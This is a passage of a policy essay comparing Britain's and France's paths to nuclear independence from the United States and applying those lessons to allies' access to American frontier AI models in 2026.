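Britain came closest to having to manage without American help in the 1960s, when the United States limited its help to basic warhead technology after Britain stopped nuclear testing. Britain still sent its Polaris submarines to sea. But its designers were already experienced and the United States kept delivering missiles, so the episode does not show how Britain would cope without the missiles.

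Chatham House points out that the United States might also gain leverage by ignoring the Mutual Defence Agreement, or threatening to. In *Britain’s nuclear deterrent depends on Trump. It’s time to change that*, the Liberal Democrats, a British opposition party, centre their case for change on this risk, arguing that the force ultimately depends on the goodwill of the American president.

In the spring of 2026 the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, told the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Parliament that Britain had to choose between leasing new missiles on whatever terms the US president set and building its own. Starmer replied, as Dombey recounts in *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work. Cost is the main difficulty, and Chatham House expects a British missile to take a long time and cost more than Trident. Defense One's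 *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026) argues for staying with the Americans, though it acknowledges that British reliance on Washington is perhaps heaviest in nuclear deterrence.

France kept developing its nuclear force when the United States withheld help, though it lost time and money. The American refusals of 1958–60 delayed its missiles, and NSAM 294 then ruled out significant help for years. When Washington froze its secret assistance in 1974, the French submarine programme continued.

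### Foreign policy and the break of 1966

In March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command, which placed members' forces under allied commanders. French forces left the command, and American and other allied troops and headquarters had to leave France by April 1967. France remained in the alliance, with the same treaty commitment to common defence.

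Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d’une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) links the break to de Gaulle's efforts to build a nuclear force under French control. France and its allies also disagreed about strategy. In 1967 NATO adopted flexible response, a plan to meet an attack at first with conventional forces or limited nuclear strikes, and to escalate only if these failed. France could not afford the conventional forces or the variety of nuclear weapons this required, and acting alone it could only threaten Soviet cities.

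French writers often present the policy as realism about alliances rather than hostility to America. IRIS (2026), a research institute in Paris, calls alliances "useful, but never absolute", which is almost what de Gaulle said in January 1963.

It is less clear that nuclear weapons made France's break with NATO's military command possible. France's only strategic weapons in 1966 were Mirage IV bombers of doubtful value. American forces remained in West Germany, between France and the Soviet army, and the North Atlantic Treaty still applied, so de Gaulle could leave the command without giving up most of the protection it provided. Pelopidas and Philippe reject the common claim that France could challenge the Cold War order because of its bomb, and the weakness of the French force in 1966 supports their view.

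The national path also helped de Gaulle because Washington was already refusing to help with French warheads and missiles, so it had little left to withhold. It suspended nuclear exchanges in 1966, and American officials resented de Gaulle's break for years, but they could not stop the French programme.

Britain had more to lose from a quarrel with the United States, but buying Polaris did not make it follow American wishes on everything. Harold Wilson's government kept British troops out of the Vietnam War while it was receiving the missiles. The clearest restriction was on nuclear diplomacy, because Macmillan needed American permission to offer France nuclear cooperation in return for British entry to the Common Market.

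Britain still commits its nuclear force to NATO. France returned to the integrated command in 2009 but kept its nuclear forces out.

### The case against the early French force

Pelopidas and Philippe argue that France had no credible deterrent until 1974 at the earliest. By then its third missile submarine had entered service, so it could keep one at sea continuously. French Pluton missiles were replacing the army's American Honest John rockets, and NATO had acknowledged that the French force contributed to deterrence. The submarine is the strongest of these reasons because it made French missiles more likely to survive an attack, which allied recognition could not do.

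Their best technical evidence concerns the bomber's range. A French air force map from 1961 showed a northern route to Moscow past Denmark and over Finland, with no return. Pelopidas and Philippe calculated whether a Mirage IV could have flown it:

1. The route from the base at Cambrai, in northern France, to Moscow was about 1,650 miles.
2. Refuelling in the air added about 300 miles, which left 1,350 miles to fly on the aircraft's own fuel.
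3. The aircraft carried about 15,000 litres and burned about 17.5 litres a mile if it flew half the distance faster than sound.
4. It could therefore fly 15,000 / 17.5 = about 860 miles, and would run out of fuel nearly 500 miles short of Moscow.

Flying more slowly would not have solved the problem. Even at the lowest estimated fuel consumption, about 12 litres a mile, the bomber's range was 1,250 miles, still 100 miles too short. British intelligence put its maximum range at 1,200 miles. The switch to low-level attack, only a year after the bomber entered service, halved its range. It never received terrain-following radar, so crews had to fly higher than was ideal to avoid crashing.

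Of the 36 bombers in front-line squadrons, only nine were ready to take off at once, one from each airfield. Nine more could be in the air within two hours, but the last nine would have needed about 18 hours.

The first bomb, the AN11, also had safety problems. Heat from its plutonium could crack the surrounding explosives, so crews had to cool the assembled weapon continuously with liquid ammonia. France did not finish testing what would happen if the explosives went off by accident until November 1965, more than a year after the bomb entered service. Some early designs had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing a much smaller explosion than intended.

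Even with working bombs, the French force would have fallen far short of de Gaulle's private aims. He spoke to his ministers of killing a quarter or half of the Russian population, or as many Russians as there were French people. Pelopidas and Philippe put this at 30 to 60 million deaths. They estimate that a 50-kiloton bomb would have killed between 40,000 and 130,000 people in a Soviet city such as Kiev or Leningrad. If all 36 bombers had each reached a city and killed 130,000 people, about 4.7 million people would have died. That would have matched de Gaulle's public claim that the force could kill millions, but no planner could expect every bomber to get through.

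French officials knew about many of these weaknesses. In July 1959 Francis Perrin, the scientific head of the CEA, warned de Gaulle that a small arsenal might create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". He thought starting a nuclear exchange would be national suicide. In 1961 General Puget, the head of the armed forces, wrote that the Mirage IV force had no deterrent value for France by itself but could give it leverage with its allies. Even Gallois, the best-known French advocate of national deterrence, seems to have told an American intelligence source in 1963 that the bombers were already obsolete. De Gaulle believed Gallois had denied saying so.

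France's silo missiles had enough range, but they could not move, and France had no radar or satellites to warn of an attack. In September 1972 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly probable that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy all 18 silos. The committee also thought the bombers' chances were very poor, even if political warning gave France time to disperse them.

An American estimate supports this. On 31 August 1973 Kissinger told Galley that 38 Soviet SS-11 missiles had a 95 per cent chance of destroying France's land-based forces, unless France had warning of the attack. That was about two missiles per silo, if the silos were the only targets. According to the US State Department record, Galley said France could by itself achieve everything except early warning. Warning might have let France launch before the Soviet missiles arrived, or at least get more bombers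 into the air.

Missiles that survived might still have failed. Foster explained at the same meeting that a nuclear explosion in space could upset a missile's electronics from 1,000 miles away. He thought the fault was easy to fix once engineers found it.

Soviet leaders do not seem to have been impressed by the French force. In March 1964, the Soviet embassy in Paris reported the American view that the force would add little to Western nuclear strength in the next few years. Pelopidas and Philippe tell a story about President Pompidou's visit to a Soviet nuclear command centre in October 1970, when the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, invited him to turn a launch key and then told him he had just destroyed France.

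### The dispute with Mongin and Vaïsse

The historians Dominique Mongin and Maurice Vaïsse published a reply in *Cold War History* in 2023, and Pelopidas and Philippe (2023) answered them in the same issue with *Response to the article ‘Unfit for purpose’*. Pelopidas and Philippe had named a book that Mongin co-edited as a typical "triumphalist" history, which studies French intentions without checking whether the weapons worked. But Vaïsse had given them access to the private papers of a French admiral.

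The exchange was partly about who should write French nuclear history. Pelopidas later described the reply as an attempt to discredit any research that did not accept the official view. He said he and Philippe had documented this "blind validation" and efforts to police other scholars. His account appears in *Roundtable Review 15-17* (Maguire, Evangelista and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of his book on nuclear choices. Pelopidas also objects that much French nuclear research comes from institutes that depend on money from the state and weapons manufacturers. He is a party to the quarrel, so his account of what Mongin and Vaïsse argued is not neutral.

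Vaïsse and Mongin's disagreement over the history is clearer in their other work. Vaïsse and his co-author Jean Doise wrote that the French force was "a reality in 1969", though it had only just become operational. Mongin puts more weight on the long term. At a 2024 conference, summarised in CEA's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), he attributed the programme's success to the continuity of French nuclear doctrine and of the organisation that carries it out. The CEA and the Charles de Gaulle Foundation organised the conference, and in their introduction to the proceedings they praise the coherence of the system de Gaulle built.

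Mongin's argument is strong for the period since the 1970s. France kept its laboratories, companies and command system going through many changes of government, and they produced the force it has now. The argument is weaker for the 1960s, because later success does not make up for the limited range of the bombers France had then. Vaïsse's date of 1969 is hard to defend if "a reality" means a force that could survive an attack, because France had no strategic missiles in service that year, on land or at sea.

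Pelopidas and Philippe overreach in a different way. They show that France chose weapons before it had a strategy and conclude that strategy did not drive the programme. Yet a government that wants a nuclear force and cannot build missiles has good reason to start with a bomber, even if it expects the first version to be poor. The experience France gained at Limeil and in the submarine yards was useful whether or not the Mirage IV could reach Moscow. Their evidence shows more convincingly that the first force was weak than that building it was irrational.

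### How much certainty deterrence needs

For Pelopidas and Philippe, a nuclear force is credible only if its leader seems willing to use it and its weapons can survive an attack, get through the enemy's defences and do the promised damage. Gallois set a much lower standard. He thought an attacker would hold back unless completely sure of escaping unacceptable damage.

Kissinger's estimate shows how far apart these standards are. If the 95 per cent was the chance of destroying the whole land-based force, a Soviet attack would have had a 5 per cent chance of leaving some French weapons intact. A military planner would call that a failed deterrent, but Gallois could answer that, to the Soviet Union, France was not worth a 5 per cent risk of losing a city.

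But to use the surviving weapons, the president would have had to order a strike on Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviet Union could then destroy France. If Soviet leaders thought there was an even chance that the president would refuse, the risk fell from 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Allowing for missile failures could lower it further. Gallois himself insisted that the retaliatory force had to be able to survive an attack, and France could not be confident of that before its missile submarines entered service.

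French leaders also saw a small French strike as a possible way to force the United States into a war, a purpose Pelopidas and Philippe call catalytic. In May 1962 Alphand, the ambassador in Washington, wrote that the force was mainly meant to trigger the use of American weapons without consulting the Americans. The following year de Gaulle told Peyrefitte that the force was "the starter".

On this view, a few bombers might be enough, since the Soviet Union would have to fear the American response as well as the French one. The risk of being drawn into a war also explains why Washington disliked a force that looked so weak. But the more France relied on drawing in American missiles, the less its force could replace the American guarantee that de Gaulle distrusted. And no one could be sure that an American president would join a nuclear war that France had started.

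The critics reasonably require that weapons survive an attack, but the ability to hit Moscow is less essential. At the August 1973 meeting, Sonnenfeldt said that Moscow would be the only Soviet city with missile defences, and Galley asked why anyone would aim at a defended city. Foster agreed with Galley. Kissinger remarked that the British always insisted on being able to hit a particular target, whose name the US government has redacted. If credibility strictly required the ability to penetrate missile defences, the British force before the Chevaline upgrade of 1982 would also be in doubt, despite its continuous patrols.

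France began to meet Gallois's test in December 1971, when its first missile submarine entered service. After the first patrol began in January 1972, the Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying the whole French force in a surprise attack, at least while the submarine was at sea. A permanent patrol took longer because France needed two submarines available at all times to guarantee one on station while others were in transit. A French admiral learned in an interview that France had an average of 1.9 available between July 1974 and August 1976, and always had two only after that. This interview, which Pelopidas and Philippe cite themselves, makes 1976 a better date than 1974 for a dependable force. A review in La Vie des idées, *Nuclear Weapons A Long Overdue Conversation*, says the force first became really credible in 1979 at the earliest.

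### A second, sovereign British system

The British debate about credibility has turned to smaller nuclear weapons. Britain has decided to buy F-35A fighters and join NATO's dual-capable aircraft mission, in which allied aircraft can carry conventional bombs or American nuclear ones. The F-35A will be able to drop the B61-12, a low-yield American bomb. The United States will keep these bombs in its custody until it releases them in a major crisis or war, so Britain will not be able to use them alone.

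In *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'*, a 2026 paper for the think tank Policy Exchange, Wyn Bowen supports the purchase but argues that Britain should also acquire a lower-level nuclear weapon of its own, separate from Trident. He starts from Britain's role as NATO's second centre of nuclear decision-making. Russia has many more short-range and low-yield weapons than NATO, and might think it could use or threaten to use one without provoking an all-out response. American forces may have to deal with China at the same time. A British weapon between conventional forces and Trident would let London respond without waiting for Washington.

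Britain has full control over launching Trident, but Bowen rightly points out that a prime minister might hesitate to use it in response to a limited attack. The F-35A fills that gap only with American permission. France already has air-launched nuclear weapons under national control, although it has officially classed all its nuclear weapons as strategic since 1996.

The new weapon would add little to the other kinds of independence if Britain again bought the missile from the United States. Building it at home would avoid relying on an American missile but cost more. Chatham House opposes adding another nuclear capability because it would be expensive and a limited nuclear exchange could get out of control. It would rather Britain spent the money on conventional forces and on the docks that maintain the existing submarines.

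## From secret exchanges to open cooperation with Washington and London

In August 1985 President Ronald Reagan asked Congress to let the United States exchange secret information about nuclear weapons safety with France, a request that Nixon and Ford had avoided making. In 2010 France and Britain signed a treaty to share a laboratory for studying warheads. In October 2026 British fighters escorted French ones on a practice nuclear strike, though France still decides alone whether to fire its weapons.

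De Gaulle had refused to put French weapons under foreign command, but he had not ruled out cooperation. Chevreuil (2025) argues in *European Deterrence at a Crossroads* that the officials who began the French programme in 1954 wanted a hedge inside the Atlantic alliance in case the American guarantee weakened. Chevreuil cites de Gaulle's 1958 proposal for a three-power directorate as evidence that French nuclear ambitions were not anti-Atlantic. Chevreuil is a French diplomat who favours a larger European role for the French force, but France's repeated requests for American help between 1958 and 1960 support the argument.

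### The 1961 agreement and what grew from it

Open American exchanges with France are based on the agreement of July 1961, although American officials wrote it to keep France away from weapon design. The law gave Congress 60 days in session to object, but too little of the session was left. Kennedy (1961), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With France for Cooperation*, asked Congress to let the agreement take effect sooner because of the Soviet threat to West Berlin, and praised de Gaulle's "staunch and determined position" in that crisis. Congress waived the waiting period, and the agreement came into force on 9 October, according to the Treaties and Other International Acts Series' *Atomic energy, cooperation in operation of atomic weapons systems for mutual defense*.

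At the hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Senator John Pastore asked whether Washington had stopped discouraging its NATO allies from building their own nuclear forces. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department replied that the policy had not changed. He added that the information could be used to train only French forces assigned to or earmarked for NATO.

The agreement's terms made it useful much later. On paper, each country promised the other whatever information they jointly judged necessary. The agreement would last until both governments chose to end it, and it required France to take part in a mutual defence arrangement but not to keep its troops under NATO command. The two countries could therefore suspend their exchanges in 1966, when de Gaulle took France out of the command but kept it in the alliance, and resume them in 1972 without negotiating a new agreement.

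The 1961 agreement provided little legal basis for detailed talks about French and American warheads, which had begun under Nixon as exchanges on nuclear safety. The 1985 amendment supplied that basis, and Reagan (1985) told Congress that it would allow cooperation on "the safety and security of nuclear activities and installations" for defence purposes. Neither country could transfer weapons, their nuclear components or nuclear material. Reagan sought no exemption from the usual procedure, so Congress had the full 30 days and then another 60 to consider the amendment and a classified letter on the details.

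Safety here means that a warhead will not explode if someone drops it or it catches fire, and security means that a thief cannot steal or use it. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times, the Bush administration said that exchanges under the amendment covered "safety, security and reliability". Reagan had not used the word "reliability" in his public message. It is the most sensitive of the three subjects, because specialists can hardly discuss whether a warhead will work without discussing how it works.

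The missile help of the 1970s seems to have gone only from the United States to France. In WMD Junction, Tertrais writes that the nuclear exchanges became "much more of a two-way street", mostly long after 1975. France had more to contribute on warheads than on missiles. American specialists had already found French safety practice equal to their own in the early 1970s, and because French designers had reached their solutions largely without American drawings, their work could serve as an independent check. Tertrais (2012), in *Entente Nucleaire*, quotes the American arms control official Ron Lehman as saying that Americans benefit from working with the British and French "sometimes because we think alike and sometimes because we don't".

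The two governments updated the agreement again in 1996, the year of France's last nuclear test. Aviation Week's undated notice *France and the U.S* probably refers to this update. It reports a new agreement, signed during the negotiations for a global test ban, to share information on the safety, security and reliability of both arsenals. Most of what the two countries have exchanged since then is secret.

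The end of testing left them all needing to assess aging warheads without test explosions. They have to rely on computer models, which they check against laboratory experiments. One method uses powerful lasers to compress a tiny pellet of fusion fuel, which for an instant reaches temperatures and pressures otherwise found in stars and hydrogen bombs. In the 1960s Washington had refused to sell advanced computers to the weapons division of the French CEA. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, later signed an agreement with the CEA to share facilities, staff, costs and results in this laser research.

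### A shared laboratory with Britain

Britain and France signed two defence treaties at Lancaster House in London on 2 November 2010, one of them nuclear. The nuclear treaty allows them to cooperate on the safety and security of weapons, on certifying that their stockpiles still work, and on countering nuclear terrorism. Its main result is EPURE, a joint laboratory at Valduc in eastern France, supported by a technology centre at Aldermaston, where Britain designs its warheads.

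At EPURE, scientists set off conventional explosives around a mock-up of a warhead part and photograph the inside with very short bursts of X-rays. These tests are called hydrodynamic because the metal flows like a liquid under the pressure of the blast. They produce no nuclear explosion. France agreed to move one of its existing X-ray machines to Valduc, Britain agreed to add another, and the two countries agreed to design a third together. The three machines would let them photograph the same test from several angles. A French parliamentary report forecast about ten tests a year.

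France agreed to pay for the first phase of the laboratory and Britain for the centre at Aldermaston, and from 2015 they were to split further costs equally. Tertrais cites an official estimate of €400–450 million for France over several decades and says sharing saves each country hundreds of millions of euros.

Each country has its own part of the building, where it can test its designs without showing them to the other. They share results only as needed and can run joint experiments. The summit declaration, which Inside Defense reprinted, describes the work as support for "our respective independent nuclear deterrent capabilities". But the treaty creates some dependence. Each country has agreed to rely on a shared facility for about half a century to help it judge whether its warheads work, and replacing that facility alone would take years. CSIS's *Northwood Declaration* notes that this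 scientific cooperation left both countries in full control of their forces.

Britain and France took nearly twenty years to build enough trust for this. In 1992 the two governments set up a joint commission in which officials compared nuclear policies and worked through imaginary crises. In the Chequers Declaration of 1995, Prime Minister John Major and President Jacques Chirac said they could not see a threat to one country's vital interests that would not also threaten the other's. Missile submarines began calling at each other's bases in 2000. French visits to the British weapons laboratory rose from a handful a year in the 1990s to more than 40 in the late 2000s, and British visits to the French laboratories rose from about a dozen to more than 70.

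### How American secrets held Britain back

Under the Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958, Britain cannot pass American nuclear secrets to a third country without permission. According to UK Defence Journal's *UK French nuclear cultures may converge says Freedman*, the strategist Lawrence Freedman thinks secrecy restrictions limit work with France more than the Polaris sales agreement does. Buying a missile does not in itself stop Britain from talking to France about other things, but most of the British programme contains American information.

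British nuclear knowledge is also hard to separate from American knowledge. In 1971 the British analyst Ian Smart called it an "alloy" of British and American data that would be "almost beyond the wit of man to re-divide", and Tertrais thinks this is probably still broadly true. The French cannot even visit British missile submarines because the submarines contain American technology, and outsiders assume that the British warheads are adapted from American designs.

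Britain had to ask Washington before sharing information with the French, and this restriction could be absurd. In the early 1970s the French navy asked the British how they managed living conditions aboard missile submarines, and Washington stopped London from answering. British officials called it the cornflakes saga because the question touched on what the crews ate. At the time the United States, which could choose what to tell the French, was secretly helping them with the missiles for France's own missile submarines.

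Later attempts ran into the same problem. In 1991–93 the two countries discussed working together on their next attack submarines, but the American agreements on nuclear propulsion were an obstacle, as was the fact that they needed the boats six years apart. Around 1997 officials tried again to cooperate, on propulsion and warhead maintenance. American opposition stopped them, and some French officials spoke of a "glass ceiling". Tertrais was working at the French defence ministry at the time.

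Some attempts at Franco-British nuclear cooperation failed for reasons other than American secrecy. In the early 1990s Britain and France came close to developing a nuclear missile for aircraft together, under an arrangement that kept the joint team from seeing inside the warhead. Britain wanted a range of 600 kilometres quickly, while France wanted 1,000 and could wait. They might have settled this, but defence budgets fell after the Cold War, and in October 1993 Britain decided not to replace its air-dropped bombs. France also offered to sell Britain its M4 submarine missile in 1978 and again in the 1980s. Tertrais believes the M4 would probably have been much cheaper than the American Trident II. Britain declined, which suggests that habit and confidence in the Americans influenced its decisions, as well as law and price.

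EPURE succeeded because it largely avoided American secrets. Britain had not yet invested much in a new facility of this kind and was not known to be cooperating closely with the United States in the same area. The treaty also does not affect either country's obligations under its other nuclear agreements. Even so, some American officials disliked the project at first.

Under the 1961 agreement, France likewise cannot pass American information to another country without permission, unless Washington has told it that the other country already has the same information. This matters less to France because it designs its own submarines, missiles and warheads, so it is free to share much more.

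### Northwood and the events of 2026

Until 2025 France and Britain had said little in public about using their nuclear forces together. In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), issued on 10 July, President Emmanuel Macron and Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that these forces "are independent, but can be coordinated". They agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both countries. They also set up a Nuclear Steering Group under the French presidency and the British Cabinet Office to coordinate nuclear policy, capabilities and operations.

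The only firm commitment is to the steering group. The leaders did not say what counts as an extreme threat or whether the response would be nuclear, and neither gave the other a say in a launch. Kippen (2025), in *UK-French Nuclear Cooperation in a New Nuclear Age*, points out that it is unclear whether they promised to coordinate or only acknowledged that they could. France also stayed out of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where every other member discusses nuclear policy, and Kippen sees no sign that France's coordination with Britain will extend to NATO's plans.

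Even so, the wording was new. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that France had never publicly said that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with any other country, and that Britain had never publicly considered doing so with anyone but the United States. IISS sees the arrangement as a possible backstop if Washington withdrew its nuclear protection from Europe. It puts the combined arsenal at about 515 warheads, 290 French and 225 British. That may be enough to threaten Russia with unacceptable damage, but Europe still could not threaten damage on the same scale as Russia can.

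British dependence on the United States weakens the backstop. IISS observes that Moscow tends to see the British force as an extension of the American one. If Russian leaders believe that, a British promise to act when Washington will not may be less credible than a French one, even though the prime minister can order a launch alone.

On 2 March 2026, at the French submarine base on the Île Longue in Brittany, Macron proposed what he called "forward deterrence". According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The problem with a French-led European deterrent*, France could send its nuclear-capable jets to allied countries, and would develop the idea with Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium and Portugal, including through shared exercises. France and Germany would have their own steering group. Host countries would have no right to use the jets' weapons or block their use, since French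 law leaves that decision to the president. The UK government (2026) strongly welcomed the proposals but added that its own deterrent remained declared to the defence of NATO.

The first joint exercise followed on 20–21 October 2026. In Exercise Rummy, British Typhoon fighters flew from Saint-Dizier, the base of France's nuclear-capable Rafales, and escorted them on a simulated long-range strike over France and the Mediterranean. The Typhoons were there to protect the strike aircraft from enemy fighters, according to Greet's *British Typhoons Escort French Rafales in First Joint Nuclear Strike Drill* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026) states that no nuclear weapons were involved and that both countries still make their own decisions.

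In 2025 Fayet's *How should Britain and France cooperate to realise the Northwood Declaration?* had called for joint nuclear exercises. IISS had expected such exercises to leave out aircraft, because the only nuclear bombs the Royal Air Force will carry are American. Britain avoided this difficulty by sending fighters with conventional weapons, so the exercise required no American secrets or bombs.

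An analyst quoted in *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (Ruitenberg, 2026) somewhat overstated the change by calling the exercise "a revolution" for a French force that had always worked in complete autonomy. An Italian tanker had taken part in a French nuclear exercise in 2022, and two German fighters had trained with two of the nuclear force's Rafales in the summer of 2026. Britain is still spending mainly on its existing approach. It plans to spend £63 billion on its deterrent over four years, including new submarines for American missiles.

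### Did France earn the cooperation?

One explanation for all this is that France earned cooperation by building things its allies wanted to learn from or share. Another is that Washington and London would have cooperated anyway once the French force existed and relations had improved. The main cases fit the two explanations differently:

| Case | What France could offer | Relations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
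| American missile help, 1971 | Little that American engineers needed | Improving | Help for France only |
| New American help, 1974 | Much the same | Poor | Freeze |
| American exchanges on warheads, from 1985 | Tested hydrogen bombs of its own design | Fairly good | Open exchange, increasingly in both directions |
| Propulsion and warhead upkeep with Britain, about 1997 | Its own reactors and warheads | Good | Stopped by American opposition |
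| Laboratory with Britain, 2010 | A site, an X-ray machine and half the later costs | Very good | Treaty |

The missile help supports the second explanation. Nixon approved it when France had almost nothing technical to offer in return. New help stopped in 1974 because of a diplomatic quarrel, not because French engineers had become less useful. Washington did gain something, since Tertrais writes that one aim of the help was to learn more about the French force.

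An exchange on warheads required more than good relations with Washington. West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Turkey signed almost the same agreement as France around 1960 and stayed in NATO's command when France left, but they had no warheads of their own to discuss. Tertrais believes that Britain was the only other country that could have received the help the United States gave France. Having nuclear weapons is not enough either, and he rejects any comparison with India, which has them and a nuclear partnership with Washington but is neither a formal ally nor a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

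France probably moved from receiving advice to exchanging it because it had its own designs. The French expert Olivier Debouzy concluded in 1991 that cooperation fails when the partners' technological levels are too unequal, and the exchanges with the Americans became more balanced as French laboratories gained experience. But the evidence is limited, because outsiders cannot see what Washington received after 1985. The amendment may also have come when it did because both governments wanted a sounder legal basis for talks they were already holding.

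Britain was willing to cooperate long before France had much to trade. In July 1963 its defence secretary, Peter Thorneycroft, proposed full nuclear cooperation to Messmer, from joint weapons programmes to coordinated forces. De Gaulle wanted a fully independent force, and nothing came of the proposal. Edward Heath, who became prime minister in 1970, tried again and did not insist on a NATO framework, but by then the French were more interested in American help with their missiles. In later years, the main obstacle on the British side was that Britain was not free to share all it knew. The laboratory became possible when both countries needed the same equipment at the same time and could save money by building it together.

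The joint flights of 2026 depend even less on technical knowledge, as the German fighters showed. They need only political agreement, which can change quickly. The IISS warned in 2025 that a nationalist government in either country might downgrade the cooperation before the end of the decade. Such a government could easily cancel the next exercise, but if it left the Valduc laboratory, it would have to find another way to check its own warheads.

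## The two paths as models for allies without frontier AI

An ally without frontier AI can use American models and chips on American conditions, or pay for its own developers and computing. In June 2026, allies learned that those conditions can change suddenly.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, which it considered minor.

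Three days later Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI*). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). DW reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security problems proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Britain's lobbying does not seem to have gained it earlier access than other countries.

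The order applied to all foreigners and came from a fear of misuse. It does not look like an attempt to gain leverage over allies, which was why Kissinger had slowed the help for French missiles. But allies still lost access. De Gaulle argued in 1963 that nobody could be certain what Washington would do in a crisis, and his argument did not depend on American bad faith.

### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

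Writers on AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that do so explicitly. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) applies the comparison to the choice European countries face, but takes Japan as its model. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it could build a bomb fairly quickly because it has a large civilian nuclear industry and a stock of separated plutonium. The paper recommends a similar reserve for Europe, which it calls "AI latency". Europe would not build a frontier model, but would keep the ability to produce a good enough substitute if it lost access to the best ones.

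Ward-Jackson and McBride reject full independence because building a European version of the whole range of digital technology would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade. They also reject simply adopting American AI, since Europe would then have nothing to fall back on. Under their plan, a group of willing countries would practise adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The countries would share data and computing, train specialists, and get government offices used to switching between suppliers. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, so that they would not have to argue about it after losing access.

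The June shutdown, a month after this article, was such a restriction. It lasted 19 days, probably too short a time for any coalition to train a new model, so the habit of switching suppliers would have been the most useful part of the plan.

British missile history suggests a weakness in the idea of a reserve. Skills fade faster than plutonium decays, and by 1980 Britain could no longer easily build a long-range missile. An AI reserve would therefore need engineers who continually build and adapt models. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a permanent programme for this.

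Tugendhat's *Nuclear powered sovereignty* describes the opposite lessons that Britain and France drew from depending on the United States. Ward-Jackson and McBride discuss neither Polaris nor the *force de frappe*. The comparisons with those programmes below are inferences from the nuclear history, not published findings.

### British access and French investment

Britain's best means of seeing frontier AI early is its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests the most advanced models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and note that safety organisations around the world use its testing tools. But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill.

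In September 2026 goodwill was not enough to guarantee the UK AI Security Institute access to new American models. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. "Because they're American companies," an official explained. The news came out two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

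The administration dropped its request in October, according to a newspaper report repeated in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American companies may therefore share unreleased models with Britain again, but Britain has no right to them, and Washington could repeat the request at any time. Britain's Polaris contract, by contrast, committed the United States to continuing supply.

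Anthropic began restricting access to its strongest models before the government intervened. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June and September the US government also influenced who would get the newest models first.

France has its own developer, Mistral, which publishes its models' weights. A researcher at the think tank Ifri told RFI that the French government had given the company a lot of support and had tried to protect it during negotiations on the EU's AI law. Mistral is some way behind the frontier. In the AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The best open-weight models are generally Chinese, so Mistral's gap is probably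 wider. Ward-Jackson and McBride see the company as a base for building a substitute below the frontier.

Computing is the larger shortage. In early 2025 Europe had about 4 per cent of the computing power used for AI worldwide, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025). The group proposed that France aim for at least a tenth of American capacity. UnHerd (2025) reported that France would dedicate one gigawatt of nuclear power to AI. Telos' *AI and the Paris–London rivalry* describes a French fast-track procedure for connecting data centres that need between 500 and 1,400 megawatts each, so one gigawatt would supply one or two of them.

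The French armed forces have extended the old theme of independence to AI. Ourahli and Mennesson's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) calls technological sovereignty an emerging pillar of French military doctrine on AI. For Europe as a whole, independence is still mostly an aim. In November, the International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argued that European allies must be able to use advanced AI in defence without the United States, and that this would require building an entire European AI ecosystem.

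### What national frontier AI would cost

Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that a country that wants real independence must compete at the frontier, and calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". He counts himself among the critics of this view and lists their doubts. Countries a little behind the frontier may do well enough, the United States may prove reliable, or today's methods may stop working and give others a chance to catch up. But he thinks the evidence against these doubts keeps growing. Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, gives his estimate that competing at the frontier would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years.

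A rough calculation compares this with the French nuclear effort:

1. Leicht's estimate comes to 500 / 4 = $125 billion a year.
2. The French defence budget for 2026 is 57.1 billion euros, or about $66 billion at $1.15 to the euro. The AI effort would cost nearly twice as much each year.
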